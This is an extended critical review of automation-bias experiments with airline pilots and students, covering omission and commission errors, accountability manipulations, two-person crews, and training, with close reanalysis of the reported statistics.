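The commission result is the study's most striking number, but it rests on a single false fire message, about the most alarming kind that EICAS can display. Pilots who obey such a message at once might be sceptical of one about a fuel imbalance or a faulty pump, where waiting carries less risk. The mini-ACFS experiment included no messages of that kind, so it cannot show how far the finding extends. An earlier study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, which the 2017 report also describes, gives some evidence that it extends beyond fires. Pilots working with a flight-planning tool leaned toward the computer's suggested route when it appeared early, even when the suggestion was poor. That task involved no fire and no drill for the pilots to follow.

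The false fire message also had no non-automated equivalent, and it isn't obvious what one would be. Without the message, pilots would have nothing to respond to. An old-fashioned red fire light would not work, because a sensor triggers it too. A more useful comparison might give some pilots the message and others an equally alarming cue from a person, such as a flight attendant calling to report flames from the engine. If pilots shut down the engine just as readily after the call, the problem would be how people respond to urgent warnings from any source, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for it.

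Skitka raised a related possibility, an "action bias", meaning a preference for doing something over doing nothing. In the mini-ACFS, following the computer meant taking action, so a pilot who distrusted EICAS but hated doing nothing in an emergency would have produced the same record as one who trusted it completely. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which the computer wrongly recommends taking no action.

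### Does flight experience help?

Mosier argues that experience can make pilots do worse in an electronic cockpit, even though experienced pilots have seen more false warnings and have had longer to learn what a healthy engine looks like. A novice works out when to begin a descent by combining calculations with what is visible outside, while an experienced pilot can look out of the window and recognize that the picture "looks right". This ability to read a situation at a glance comes from years of flying. It works well for runways and clouds but badly for digits and autopilot modes, because a wrong setting can look almost the same as a right one, as it did in the Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg. Experienced pilots may be quicker to see a familiar pattern on the panel, even when it isn't there.

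The argument is plausible, but the evidence Mosier gives for it, phantom memory in the 1998 and 2001 studies, is not enough to fully support it. Everyone in those studies was a professional airline pilot, so their false memories show that experience does not prevent the error. To show that experience makes it worse, a study would have to find more false memories among more experienced pilots than among less experienced ones, or among pilots than among novices given the same panel.

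No measure of experience could correlate with the shutdown decision, because every pilot who met the false fire message made the same choice. The remaining measure is how many of the three silent faults a pilot missed. This scale is very coarse, and a pilot who happened to be looking at the radio at the right moment scores better than an equally careful pilot who was not.

With 25 pilots, a correlation between hours flown and faults missed would have to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of that size would run from just above zero to about 0.69, so the true relationship could be very strong or practically absent. For a correlation of zero, the interval would run from about −0.40 to 0.40. If the true correlation were 0.3, a meaningful handicap for senior pilots, a study of this size would detect it only about three times in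 ten. Finding either "no effect" or "more experience, more misses" would therefore be weak evidence, and a second sample of 25 could easily reverse the result.

Even a solid correlation would be hard to interpret. Pilots with more hours are older, and attention and eyesight change with age. They are also more likely to be captains, used to having a first officer do some of the monitoring, so flying alone might handicap them more. But senior pilots of the 1990s had mostly learned on older aircraft without computer screens, which should have made them more inclined to check the basic instruments. Total hours don't separate these effects. Hours spent with automation that never failed would be more relevant to the theory, as would the number of times a pilot had personally caught an automation error.

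In the 2001 crew study, the best predictors of performance on the experimental flights were the importance of the event and how the pilots had done on an earlier control flight. The control-flight result suggests that some pilots are consistently better monitors than others. Experience could still have a smaller effect, but an airline would apparently learn more about which pilots are likely to miss a wrongly loaded altitude by watching them fly one leg than by checking how much flying they have logged.

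## Laboratory comparison: the same task with and without an automated aid

Mosier and colleagues had no flights without automation to compare with the 55 percent miss rate in the mini-ACFS, so they could not tell how many of those misses the automation caused.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the missing comparison with 80 undergraduates on the W/PANES desktop task. They published the experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, and it is also the first study in Skitka's report to NASA. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid (AMA), while the other half had to notice every event without prompts.

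### One hundred events in 67 minutes

Each student sat alone in a cubicle with a joystick and a box of buttons. After spoken instructions and two five-minute practice runs with feedback, the student flew eight "flights" of 8 minutes 20 seconds each, with a break halfway. The student had to steer throughout each flight. The software moved the target circle by adding several sine waves together, which made its motion smooth but hard to predict.

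The flights included 100 events, about one every 40 seconds. Fifty-six involved a single gauge, 22 called for the reset button, and 22 were waypoints on the map. The gauges returned to normal by themselves, so a student who looked away for too long could miss an event and never know. The researchers used twelve different orders of flights so that no event always came late, when people were tired.

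The aid handled 88 events correctly. It failed to announce six others (two single gauges, two resets and two waypoints) and gave six wrong directives, spread over the same three types. A wrong directive might report that a normal gauge was in the red, or name the wrong button when the reset button was needed.

The students in the aided group seem to have understood the researchers' warning that the aid, unlike the gauges, could err. Afterwards, all 40 recalled that the gauges were accurate. Three described the aid as 100 percent reliable, but when asked how often it had erred, those three gave figures above zero.

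Skitka scored leniently, counting an omission error only if the student made no response, since even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something.

### What the aid did to vigilance

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41 percent), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 to 2.9 events. More than nine in ten of the aided group's misses therefore came from having the aid. This is the clearest result in the series, and no experiment with pilots in the series has an equivalent.

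The discussion in Skitka's report and Skitka's abstract both give a different figure for the aided group's accuracy on these six events, 65 percent. But 2.44 misses out of six means 59 percent accuracy. The 65 percent was probably taken by mistake from the commission errors, since students followed 65 percent of the wrong directives. Aviation Today, working from the published paper, reports 65 percent for commission errors and 41 percent for misses.

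The report also contains a harmless inconsistency in its degrees of freedom, which imply about 64 students for the omission test, the most important comparison, and 79 for the other tests. The omission test appears to have included all 79, because its reported statistic is too large for 64 students with those averages and that spread but fits 79 almost exactly. Either the degrees of freedom contain a misprint or the analysis included extra factors.

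Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between the groups, so the aided students do not seem to have steered better by ignoring the gauges. They also rated the task just as difficult as the unaided students did and reported just as much effort. Some of the attention that left the gauges may have gone to the message window, which sat in the opposite corner from the map and gave students a reason to keep glancing at it. Without an eye tracker, the experiment could not show whether this happened or the students simply slackened.

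Skitka concluded that automation bias is "unique to automated decision making contexts". The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because it compared a computer's prompts only with no prompts. It did not include a human lookout who called out 94 events in 100, and people might relax just as much with a lookout. According to Aviation Today, Skitka's explanation was that people clap and cheer less hard in a group than alone, and may treat the computer as another member of the group. That reasoning would also apply to a human lookout. The comparison does rule out the possibility that the misses came from a general carelessness that students would have shown with or without help.

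### Following the wrong directives

Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, another nine followed five, and one followed none.

Like the false fire message, the wrong directives have no equivalent without automation, but the students without the aid give a rough idea of how often people press wrong buttons unprompted. They missed, or pressed the wrong button for, about 18 percent of the routine events, so accidental errors would not produce an error rate of 65 percent.

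The commission errors are also harder than the misses to justify as a reasonable way to save effort. The students failed to catch wrong directives more often than they missed unannounced events, even though wrong directives took less effort to catch. Students have to scan the gauges constantly to notice an event that the aid has failed to announce, but they can check a directive with one glance because the message tells them when and where to look.

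### When an imperfect aid is worth having

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the students without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for that advantage is wide, from about 0.5 to 9.4 events.

The total hides a large gain and two losses. On the 88 routine events, the aided group averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided group 71.85. The remaining 12 events pulled the other way:

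- routine events: 83.03 − 71.85 = +11.18
- events the aid failed to announce: 3.56 − 5.82 = −2.26
- events with a wrong directive: 2.08 − 6 = −3.92

The sum is +5.00, which matches the reported difference apart from rounding. (The 6 in the last line is an inference. The unaided group's total only adds up if those students got full credit on all six events for which the other group received a wrong directive. If some of those events did call for a button, the unaided students would probably have got a few wrong, and the aid's true advantage would be slightly larger.)

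Skitka remarks that the aided students performed almost exactly at the reliability of the aid, which was right 88 percent of the time. The students responded correctly to between five and six of its 12 failures and made errors on about five of the events it got right, so they were not simply copying it. A student who pressed whatever button the message named, without error, would have scored 88, and the real students' monitoring improved on that by less than one event.

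The same figures give a rough idea of how good an aid has to be. Each event the aid handled correctly gained about 0.127 of a correct response (11.18 / 88). Each failure cost about 0.515 (6.18 / 12), averaging the silent failures and the wrong directives. Let r be the share of events that the aid gets right, and let k be how many times worse a mistake is when the aid has failed than on a routine event. The aid is worth having if

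0.127 × r > k × 0.515 × (1 − r)

With k = 1, the two sides are equal when r is about 0.80. An aid that fails on more than one event in five would leave these students worse off than no aid.

| Share of events the aid gets right | Change in correct responses per 100 events | Value of k above which the aid does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 0 | 1.0 |
| 88% (the experiment) | +5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | +9.5 | 4.7 |
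| 99% | +12 | 24 |
| 99.9% | +13 | about 250 |

So the aid in the experiment, which raised total accuracy, would do net harm if a mistake on one of its failures were just twice as harmful as a routine mistake. In W/PANES all misses count equally, so k is 1. On a flight deck k can be very large. A pilot who copies down a frequency wrongly loses a few seconds, whereas one who obeys a false fire message shuts down a working engine. Skitka gives a reason to expect the most serious cases to coincide with the aid's failures: designers cannot program for every contingency. The situations they don't foresee are unusual ones, which in an aircraft are often dangerous.

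The table assumes that people check equally often however reliable the aid is, which is doubtful. A student whose aid failed once in 1,000 events might stop looking at the gauges altogether. But even if nobody caught a failure, the loss from each one would rise only from 0.515 to about 0.985, so the limits on k would fall by roughly half. At 99 percent reliability, the aid would still add more than 11 correct responses per 100 events. Greater reliability makes people more likely to miss each failure but still reduces the total number of errors. Whether it reduces the total harm depends on k, which this experiment did not measure.

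### What the students thought of the aid

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overrating it does not explain these results. They estimated afterwards that it had announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its directives were right, when both true figures were 94 percent. Although people who think an alarm misses nearly one event in five have good reason to watch the gauges, these students still missed 41 percent of the unannounced events.

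Skitka also looked at which students made the most errors, but the report's text and table contradict each other. According to the text, students who thought the aid most reliable were the least likely to err. The table correlates errors with students' estimates of the percentage of occasions on which the aid had failed. For wrong directives, the correlation is −0.35 with omission errors and −0.44 with commission errors. If the table is labelled correctly, students who thought the aid failed less often tended to make more errors.

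The table is probably right. The text describes the students' failure estimates as a measure of "perceived system reliability", and someone who forgot that a high number meant an unreliable aid would reach this reversed conclusion. Skitka found the overall picture "somewhat contradictory" because students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 and 0.59). Correcting the reversed sentence removes the contradiction.

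The direction of causation is less clear, because the students filled in the questionnaire after the flights. A student who checked the gauges and caught four wrong directives would naturally report that the aid gave many, while one who obeyed all six might have noticed nothing wrong. Vigilance would then have caused the low opinion of the aid, rather than the reverse. The same problem affects the strongest correlation in the table, 0.66, between commission errors and agreement that the aid let the student "off-load responsibility". Asking for these opinions after the practice runs, before any of the planted failures, would have helped.

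### From students to airliners

The students had ten minutes of practice, whereas airline pilots have years of experience scanning instruments. The mini-ACFS results make it unlikely that such experience makes pilots immune to automation bias, and a much later experiment in medicine suggests that expertise reduces the bias considerably but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the inexperienced ones.

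That study planted 12 errors in 40 cases, an even higher rate than in W/PANES, so its results are also hard to apply to equipment in service. The W/PANES aid failed about once every five and a half minutes. Each failure the students noticed reminded them to watch the gauges, but a pilot whose flight management system has loaded every altitude correctly for a year gets no such reminders. The 41 percent miss rate might therefore be too low for pilots, although their training and the stakes suggest it is too high. There is no way to tell how far these effects offset each other, so the 41 percent figure should be applied only to the students.

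Some cockpit warnings are wrong far more often than the AMA was. In *Aircraft Cargo Compartment Smoke Detector Alarm Incidents on U.S.-Registered Aircraft, 1974-1999*, Blake (2000) counted 200 false alarms for every real one over the last five years of that period. Even good detectors can produce this ratio. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm once in 100,000 flights, and a real cargo fire occurs once in 20 million. The detector is right on almost every flight, yet 200 of every 201 alarms are false. A single reliability figure like the AMA's 88 percent cannot describe such a detector.

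It also matters whether the crew can check the alarm. According to Blake, the usual procedure for a cargo smoke alarm is to shut off the ventilation, discharge the extinguishing agent if there is any, and land at the nearest suitable airport. A crew that can't reach the hold is right to do this even though the alarm is almost certainly false, because they can't look for a fire and a real one could destroy the aircraft. On some aircraft the crew can reach the compartment, and in several incidents they inspected it and found no fire. The W/PANES students could always check by glancing at gauges they knew to be accurate, so their commission errors bear most directly on warnings that a pilot can verify in seconds.

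The basic pattern, in which an aid helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong, also appears outside W/PANES. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, again with a no-software control condition. Correct alerts cut errors by 59 percent, and incorrect ones raised them by 87 percent. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 29 percent more prescribing errors than they did without the software, and most of those errors were serious enough to harm a patient.

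## Accountability experiments with pilots and students

Students who agreed that the monitoring aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Skitka concluded that automation bias comes partly from people handing responsibility to the machine. If so, holding people accountable for the result might lead them to resume checking. The group tested this with airline pilots and with students, and only the students made clearly fewer errors.

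### Why having to explain a decision might change it

The idea came from experiments on everyday judgments, many of them by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in the 1980s. Wilkins (2019) reviews this work in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. People who expected to justify their judgments gave less weight to what they learned first and were less inclined to attribute someone's behavior to character while ignoring the situation. Tetlock and Kim also found that these people processed information more thoroughly and self-critically.

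The finding about early information is relevant to the cockpit because a warning message is often the first thing a pilot learns about an engine problem. The pilot checks the gauges afterwards, if at all. A pilot who gives less weight to first information should be slower to conclude that the engine is on fire and more open to a normal temperature reading.

In a 1999 review that Wilkins cites, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually helped most when people knew about it before they decided and did not know their audience's views. This is probably because people who have already decided can put their effort into defending the decision, and people who know what the audience wants to hear can just say it. People who can do neither prepare best by looking for weak points in their own reasoning.

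The prediction for pilots was less obvious than it may seem, because accountability could also push them toward relying on the computer. A pilot who shuts down a working engine can explain that the aircraft reported a fire, but ignoring a real fire message is much harder to justify. Pilots may therefore behave differently if they expect to be asked "Did you respond to the warning?" rather than "How did you know it was true?"

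Taking in more information is not always better. When only one or two cues are useful, people who expect to justify themselves may give too much weight to the irrelevant ones. This was hardly a risk in W/PANES, the students' desktop flight task, where the gauges and map were always right. The risk is greater on a flight deck with several alerts showing at once.

### The pilots who expected to explain themselves

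In the 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues led some of the pilots to expect that they would have to justify their performance. The researchers found no significant difference between these pilots and the rest.

This result provides very little evidence about omission errors. Each pilot faced three silent faults and missed about 1.6 of them on average. If missing one fault was independent of missing another, the standard deviation was about 0.84 faults per pilot. If the experimenters had divided the pilots into groups of 12 and 13, and both groups had missed the same average number, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect would still have run from 0.7 fewer misses per pilot to 0.7 more. Accountability could have cut misses by about a third, from 2.0 per pilot to 1.3, and this experiment might easily have failed to detect it.

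The result for the commission error is more informative and more discouraging. Every pilot who received the false fire message shut down the engine, including any who expected to explain the decision afterwards. If ten pilots who expected to explain themselves received the message, the true shutdown rate for such pilots was probably at least 69 percent. Accountability might have prevented the error in a few pilots in a larger sample, but it clearly did not prevent it reliably.

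### The pilots who felt accountable

Mosier and her colleagues then regrouped the pilots by how accountable they reported feeling, regardless of their assigned group. Pilots who reported an internalized sense of accountability for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and significantly less likely to make errors. Since every pilot who received the fire message shut down the engine, the difference in errors must have come from the silent faults.

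Burdick and colleagues had reported a similar result in 1996, from two groups of participants. They presented accountability as a "debiasing" intervention, but their abstract compares people who "perceived themselves as accountable" with people who did not. This is much weaker evidence that the intervention works than a comparison between people the experimenters made accountable and people they did not.

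The experimenters did not assign how accountable each pilot felt. A conscientious pilot may both feel answerable for the flight and keep checking the altimeter, without the feeling affecting the checking. Made-up numbers show how large a difference this could produce. Suppose half of all pilots are careful and miss 1.0 of the three faults on average, while the rest miss 2.2, and that 80 percent of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, compared with 30 percent of the others. The pilots who say they feel accountable will then miss about 1.3 faults each and the remaining pilots about 1.9, even though feeling accountable has no effect.

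Some pilots are probably consistently better monitors than others. In the 2001 crew study, performance on an earlier control flight was among the best predictors of performance on the experimental flights.

The researchers also made this comparison post hoc, after seeing that the planned one had failed. Researchers can use a questionnaire to divide 25 people into two groups in many ways, and some will produce a significant difference by luck. If they try ten unrelated divisions, the chance that at least one passes the usual 0.05 test is about 40 percent. The 1996 paper makes luck alone a less likely explanation, although some of its participants may have been the same pilots.

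None of this means that the feeling has no effect. The failed manipulation and the successful correlation could both be right, if telling pilots that they will have to explain themselves barely changes how accountable they feel. Roughly,

change in misses = change in the share of pilots who feel accountable × misses that the feeling prevents

If the instruction raised the share of pilots who felt accountable from 50 to 70 percent, and feeling accountable prevented one miss per pilot, a very large effect, the instruction would reduce the average by only 0.2 misses. The experimenters would have needed about 280 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

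### Accountable for what?

In the student experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 181 students in five conditions. One group was not accountable for anything in particular. The other four expected to answer for their overall performance, accuracy, response speed, or tracking of the moving target, respectively.

| What the students had to answer for | Does checking the gauges help with it? | Omission and commission errors |
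|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | The comparison level |
| Overall performance | Yes | Fewer of both |
| Accuracy | Yes | Fewer of both |
| Response speed | It helps to notice events, but slows the response to a message | No reduction |
| Tracking | No, it takes attention from the target | No reduction |

Attention plausibly explains the pattern. Students accountable for accuracy benefit from looking at a gauge before obeying a message, while those accountable for speed benefit from pressing the button as soon as the message appears, and those accountable for tracking do best by watching the target. Accountability did not make students more careful in general, so an organization that holds people accountable for speed shouldn't expect them to check the computer more.

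The results for speed and tracking call for some caution because each of the five conditions had only about 36 students. In Skitka's experiment comparing pairs of students with students working alone, the standard deviation for commission errors was about 1.9 out of six. If scores varied that much here, a comparison between two conditions would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about one and a quarter errors, so a smaller benefit from accountability for speed could have gone undetected. The accuracy group beat the control group and the speed group did not, but concluding that accountability for accuracy works better than accountability for speed would require comparing those two groups directly.

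The experiment also used a second monitor to record verification, because error counts alone cannot show whether a student checked. Skitka and colleagues concluded that omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, while commission errors came from a mix of ignoring the other information and believing that the aid's judgment was better. It is easy to see how accountability could reduce errors that come from not looking. It is less clear why it should help someone who has looked at the gauge and still trusts the computer more, unless preparing to defend that belief makes it seem less convincing.

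### A goal or an audience?

A serious objection to the student experiment is that it may not have tested accountability at all. The students who were accountable for accuracy had a person to answer to, but they were also told clearly that accuracy mattered, and the control group had neither. People tend to work harder and do better with a specific goal than when they are just told to do their best, so the clear statement might have been enough to produce the effect on its own.

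The results for the speed and tracking groups fit this objection rather well. Those students also expected to answer to somebody, but their errors did not fall, so that expectation alone was not enough. They lacked a goal that gave them a reason to check the gauges.

The results for the overall-performance group fit this objection less well. If the effect depends on specific goals, a goal as vague as "overall performance" should do little to increase effort, yet these students made fewer errors of both kinds. A defender of the objection could reply that even a vague goal told the students that the gauges and waypoints counted, while the control group may have assumed that steering was the main job because it took most of their attention. That is possible, but the explanation would then apply to almost any instruction, not just to specific goals.

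In the separate experiment with pairs and single students, Skitka told one group that they *must* verify every directive. Although this goal was very specific, it did not significantly reduce commission errors. So naming the desired behavior is not always enough, which makes it more likely that the expected justification contributed something. This evidence is indirect, because the two experiments gave different instructions to different students.

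The student experiment lacked a group who were told that accuracy mattered most but that nobody would ask them about it afterwards. If that group had done as well as the students who expected to justify their accuracy, the instruction alone would have been enough. This matters to an airline because setting clearer priorities takes little work, whereas making pilots justify their performance requires someone to review the flights and question the crews, which pilots may not welcome. Pilots who answer to company supervisors also seem to criticize themselves less after a close call, so an airline that relied on pressure from above could lose some of what its pilots would otherwise learn from their mistakes.

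### Why the pilots might differ from the students

Perhaps the professional pilots already felt accountable. They can lose their licences, examiners regularly check their flying, and they are responsible for other people's lives at work. Having to explain a simulator session to a researcher would add little. A student taking part for course credit starts with almost no responsibility for the imaginary aircraft, so an accountability instruction can have more effect.

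This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Some pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues evidently did not report feeling accountable, and they made more errors than those who did, so there was room for improvement. Professional accountability may be a settled habit that some pilots have and others lack, and that a few sentences from an experimenter cannot create.

It may also be hard to make a pilot in a NASA simulator feel unaccountable, because the pilot knows that researchers are running the session, even if they say the pilot won't have to justify anything. The two groups in the 1998 experiment may therefore have felt about equally accountable.

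The accountability manipulations also differed. The students' instructions separated accuracy from speed and tracking, and the benefit depended on which of these a student had to answer for. A pilot who expects to justify a whole flight might prepare to defend the smoothness of the descent or the speed of the emergency drill. In the engine fire, wanting to look prompt and decisive could have encouraged pilots to shut down the engine.

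Sample size may be the best explanation for why accountability had a significant effect in students but not in pilots. Suppose it reduces errors by half a standard deviation in both groups. An experiment with 25 pilots would detect that effect about one time in five, while comparing the roughly 72 students in the two successful conditions with the other 109 would detect it about nine times in ten. We should therefore expect this pattern of results even if pilots and students respond identically. To show that pilots are less responsive, researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects, and with so few pilots that test would have very little statistical power.

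More pilots would have given a better estimate of accountability's effect on silent faults. But every pilot shut down the engine after the false fire message, which already rules out a large effect on that error.

### Later tests without pilots

By 2019, Wilkins could find only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation: the 2000 student experiment and Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In the 2017 experiment, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat search task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. According to Wilkins, both experiments found that accountability reduced omission and commission errors. Wilkins's count leaves out the 1998 pilot experiment, so readers who relied on it would see only the successful experiments.

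The combat task suggests that the benefit is not limited to W/PANES, but its aid was wrong 40% of the time, which makes it even less like airline equipment than the aid in W/PANES.

Wilkins also pointed out that in the earlier research the experimenter was present and acted as an authority figure. Participants may have been complying with the experimenter more than preparing to explain themselves. Airline pilots usually fly without a supervisor in the cockpit, so an effect that needed one would be of limited use.

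Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told the game was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in the scores of both the player and the partner. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the study's measure of accountability, or in any of six workload ratings.

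The three significant results out of eleven may amount to one, because sharing resources in such a game presumably affects both players' scores. Three would be unlikely by chance if the eleven measures were independent, but the chance of at least one false positive in eleven independent tests is about 43 percent. The comparison group is also a problem, because people who believe that nobody is collecting data may stop trying. The difference between the groups could then come from their reduced effort rather than from extra care among the people expecting an interview. Workers are rarely told that nobody is collecting data, and airline pilots fly with recorders running.

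Wilkins noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments were short. An airline pilot who has promised to justify every decision may fly for months before the automation does anything that needs explaining.

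## Crew experiments: two people compared with one

Each airline pilot has the other pilot watching for the whole flight. Apart from the early checklist work, the researchers had mostly tested people working alone, so nobody knew whether a second person would catch what the first missed. In the late 1990s they ran two experiments to find out, one with students in Chicago and one with airline crews at Ames.

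### Reasons to expect a partner to help, and reasons not to

Two people have two chances to notice a gauge in the red or a message that doesn't match the instruments. Skitka also considered whether a partner's mere presence might make people work better, an effect psychologists call social facilitation. In a 1920 experiment by Allport, 93 percent of participants thought of more word associations in company than alone. In other experiments, people did worse in company, especially on unfamiliar or complex tasks. Zajonc proposed in 1965 that company strengthens whatever response a person is already most inclined to make, which would explain both results.

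Skitka assumed that in a flight task this response is to watch the instruments. It could just as well be to press the button named in the message, since someone whose aid is usually right gets far more practice at following it than at catching its errors. In that case, a partner would make commission errors more likely.

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working as part of a group. Harkins and Szymanski (1989) had people watch a computer screen for brief flashes, a task similar to watching gauges. People in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Those in groups also thought of only 75 percent as many uses for a common object.

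Loafing on that scale could wipe out the benefit of a second observer. Let p be the chance that a person working alone misses an event. Two people who watch just as carefully, and independently of each other, both miss it with probability p². If each of them misses twice as many events as before, the pair misses

(2p)² = 4p²

which is more than p whenever p is above one quarter. The students with an aid in Skitka's earlier experiment missed 41 percent of unannounced events, so for people like them a doubling would leave the pair worse off than one person.

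### Forty-eight pairs and forty-eight individuals

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt published the student experiment in 2000 as *Automation Bias and Errors*. The experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the W/PANES desktop task over four flights, during which the automated monitoring aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

In each pair, the experimenters chose one student at random to be the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for navigation and radio calls. The co-pilot had no button. If only the co-pilot noticed a red gauge, the pair could catch the event only if the co-pilot spoke up within the ten seconds before the gauge returned to normal.

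Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives (54 percent). Fewer than 30 percent made three or more omission errors, and almost 80 percent made two or more commission errors. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either kind of error.

The journal article's abstract puts this more strongly, describing teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to err. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, likewise describes crews and single decision-makers as equally subject to automation bias, and concludes that deciding as a team is not a suitable remedy. But Skitka's report states only that pairs and individuals did not differ significantly, and gives no separate averages for them. How much this result rules out depends on how small a difference the experiment could have detected with 48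 pairs and 48 individuals.

### What two independent observers would have caught

Suppose a student working alone misses 31 percent of unannounced events. Two such students, watching independently, would both miss

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent. Over six events, a pair would average 0.6 misses instead of 1.85.

Real partners are unlikely to do that well. Independence requires that one partner's miss make the other's no more likely, and two students at one screen may both be reading the same message when a gauge goes red. If c is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an event is

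p² + c × p × (1 − p)

With c = 0.5, a pair would miss about 20 percent, so half of the hoped-for improvement disappears even though neither partner is loafing.

Each partner may also watch a little less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite Sagan's (2004) calculation of what happens if each extra person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 percent. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but beyond that, adding people makes the team less reliable, and a large enough team does worse than one person alone.

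The table applies these possibilities to the student experiment, assuming that individuals miss 31 percent and that scores in each group have the overall standard deviation of 1.81 misses.

| How the partners behave | Events a pair would miss | Chance that the experiment would detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each as careful as someone alone | 10% | Over 90% |
| Independent, each catching 15% fewer events | 17% | About 60% |
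| Each as careful as someone alone, correlation of 0.5 | 20% | About 40% |
| Independent, each missing twice as many events | 38% | About 25% |

So the null result is good evidence against the first row of the table. The evidence is a little stronger than the table suggests, because 31 percent is an average over pairs and individuals together. If the pairs had worked as independent observers, that average would imply that individuals missed about 43 percent and pairs about 19 percent, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that wide.

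All the other rows remain possible. Even if the two groups had averaged the same number of misses, the 95 percent confidence interval would have run from about 0.7 fewer misses per pair to 0.7 more, so a partner could have been preventing well over a third of the misses. A safeguard that effective would be very valuable to an airline, so "equally likely" is the wrong description of this result.

Comparing two experiments gives a rough check on whether partners prevented commission errors. Students with the ordinary training followed 64 percent of wrong directives, although about half of these scores came from pairs. In the earlier experiment, students who all worked alone followed 65 percent. If partners had been stopping many commission errors, the first figure should have been noticeably lower. The omission error rate was 31 percent, against 41 percent in the earlier experiment, which is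 consistent with partners helping. But the earlier students flew eight flights, not four, and a comparison between separate experiments is weak evidence.

### Do partners check less?

Loafing is the obvious explanation for why a second person did not help, but the student experiment could not confirm it. Cymek and colleagues point out that Skitka's group did not directly measure how much each person monitored. The multiplication problems may also explain the result, since the co-pilots were told to finish as many as they could do accurately. Every pair had this task, so the experiment cannot distinguish co-pilots who left the gauges to the pilot from those who were busy with arithmetic.

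Cymek and colleagues directly measured how people checked an automated system. They gave 36 people, nearly all students, three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. In one task, the system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. To verify the diagnosis, the participant had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, all correct, to imitate very reliable equipment.

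Some participants believed they were solely responsible for the checking. Others met a partner and learned that a check by either of them would count for both. Partners sat side by side, separated by a movable wall, and were not allowed to talk.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Over the session, the number of checks rose slightly among people working alone and fell slightly among those with partners. This is direct evidence of loafing. Fatigue from a long watch does not explain the decline, because people who worked alone for just as long showed no decline.

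If a diagnosis counts as checked when either partner checked it, the pairs checked 125, compared with 112 for people working alone. Cymek and colleagues note that this difference was not significant (p = 0.18) and conclude that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person.

The experiment gives decent evidence that individuals check less when they have a partner, but only weak evidence that a pair does no better than one person. Two independent people who each checked as often as someone working alone would together have checked about 137 diagnoses, 25 more than one person. The real pairs gained 13, about half as much. The 95 percent confidence interval for their gain runs from about 6 fewer checks to 31 more, so it includes both no benefit and the full benefit that redundancy theory predicts.

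It is also hard to say whether pairs would do better or worse in a real cockpit. Pilots can talk, so a busy pilot can ask the other to watch the altitude, which should reduce the gaps, but they can also talk each other into the same mistake. Forty-eight minutes is also short for a flight. The pairs' clearest advantage came in about the first eight minutes, and if the downward trend continued over several hours, the second person might add very little by the end.

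### Training and the word "Verify"

Skitka's group also tested two remedies in the same student experiment. The first was a display prompt that showed half the participants the word "Verify" with every directive. The second was training, which had three versions. In the ordinary version, the experimenters told participants that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and map. In the second, they said that participants *must* check every directive. In the third, they gave the same instruction, explained that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

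| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Explanation of automation bias, plus verification | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Skitka reports that the third group made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the others, while training had no significant effect on omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract instead credits the training with reducing omission errors. The abstract is almost certainly mistaken, because the full report and the journal article both place the reduction in commission errors, and the report gives the averages.

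The evidence for the training result is weaker than the reported statistic suggests. Skitka gives an F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, of 12.80. With 32 pairs or individuals per group, the averages and standard deviations in the table give an F of only about 3.8. The mean square between groups, which is used to calculate F, is about 12.6, so it may have been reported as F by mistake. An F of 3.8 is still significant, with p at about 0.03, but it does not support every comparison Skitka draws from it.

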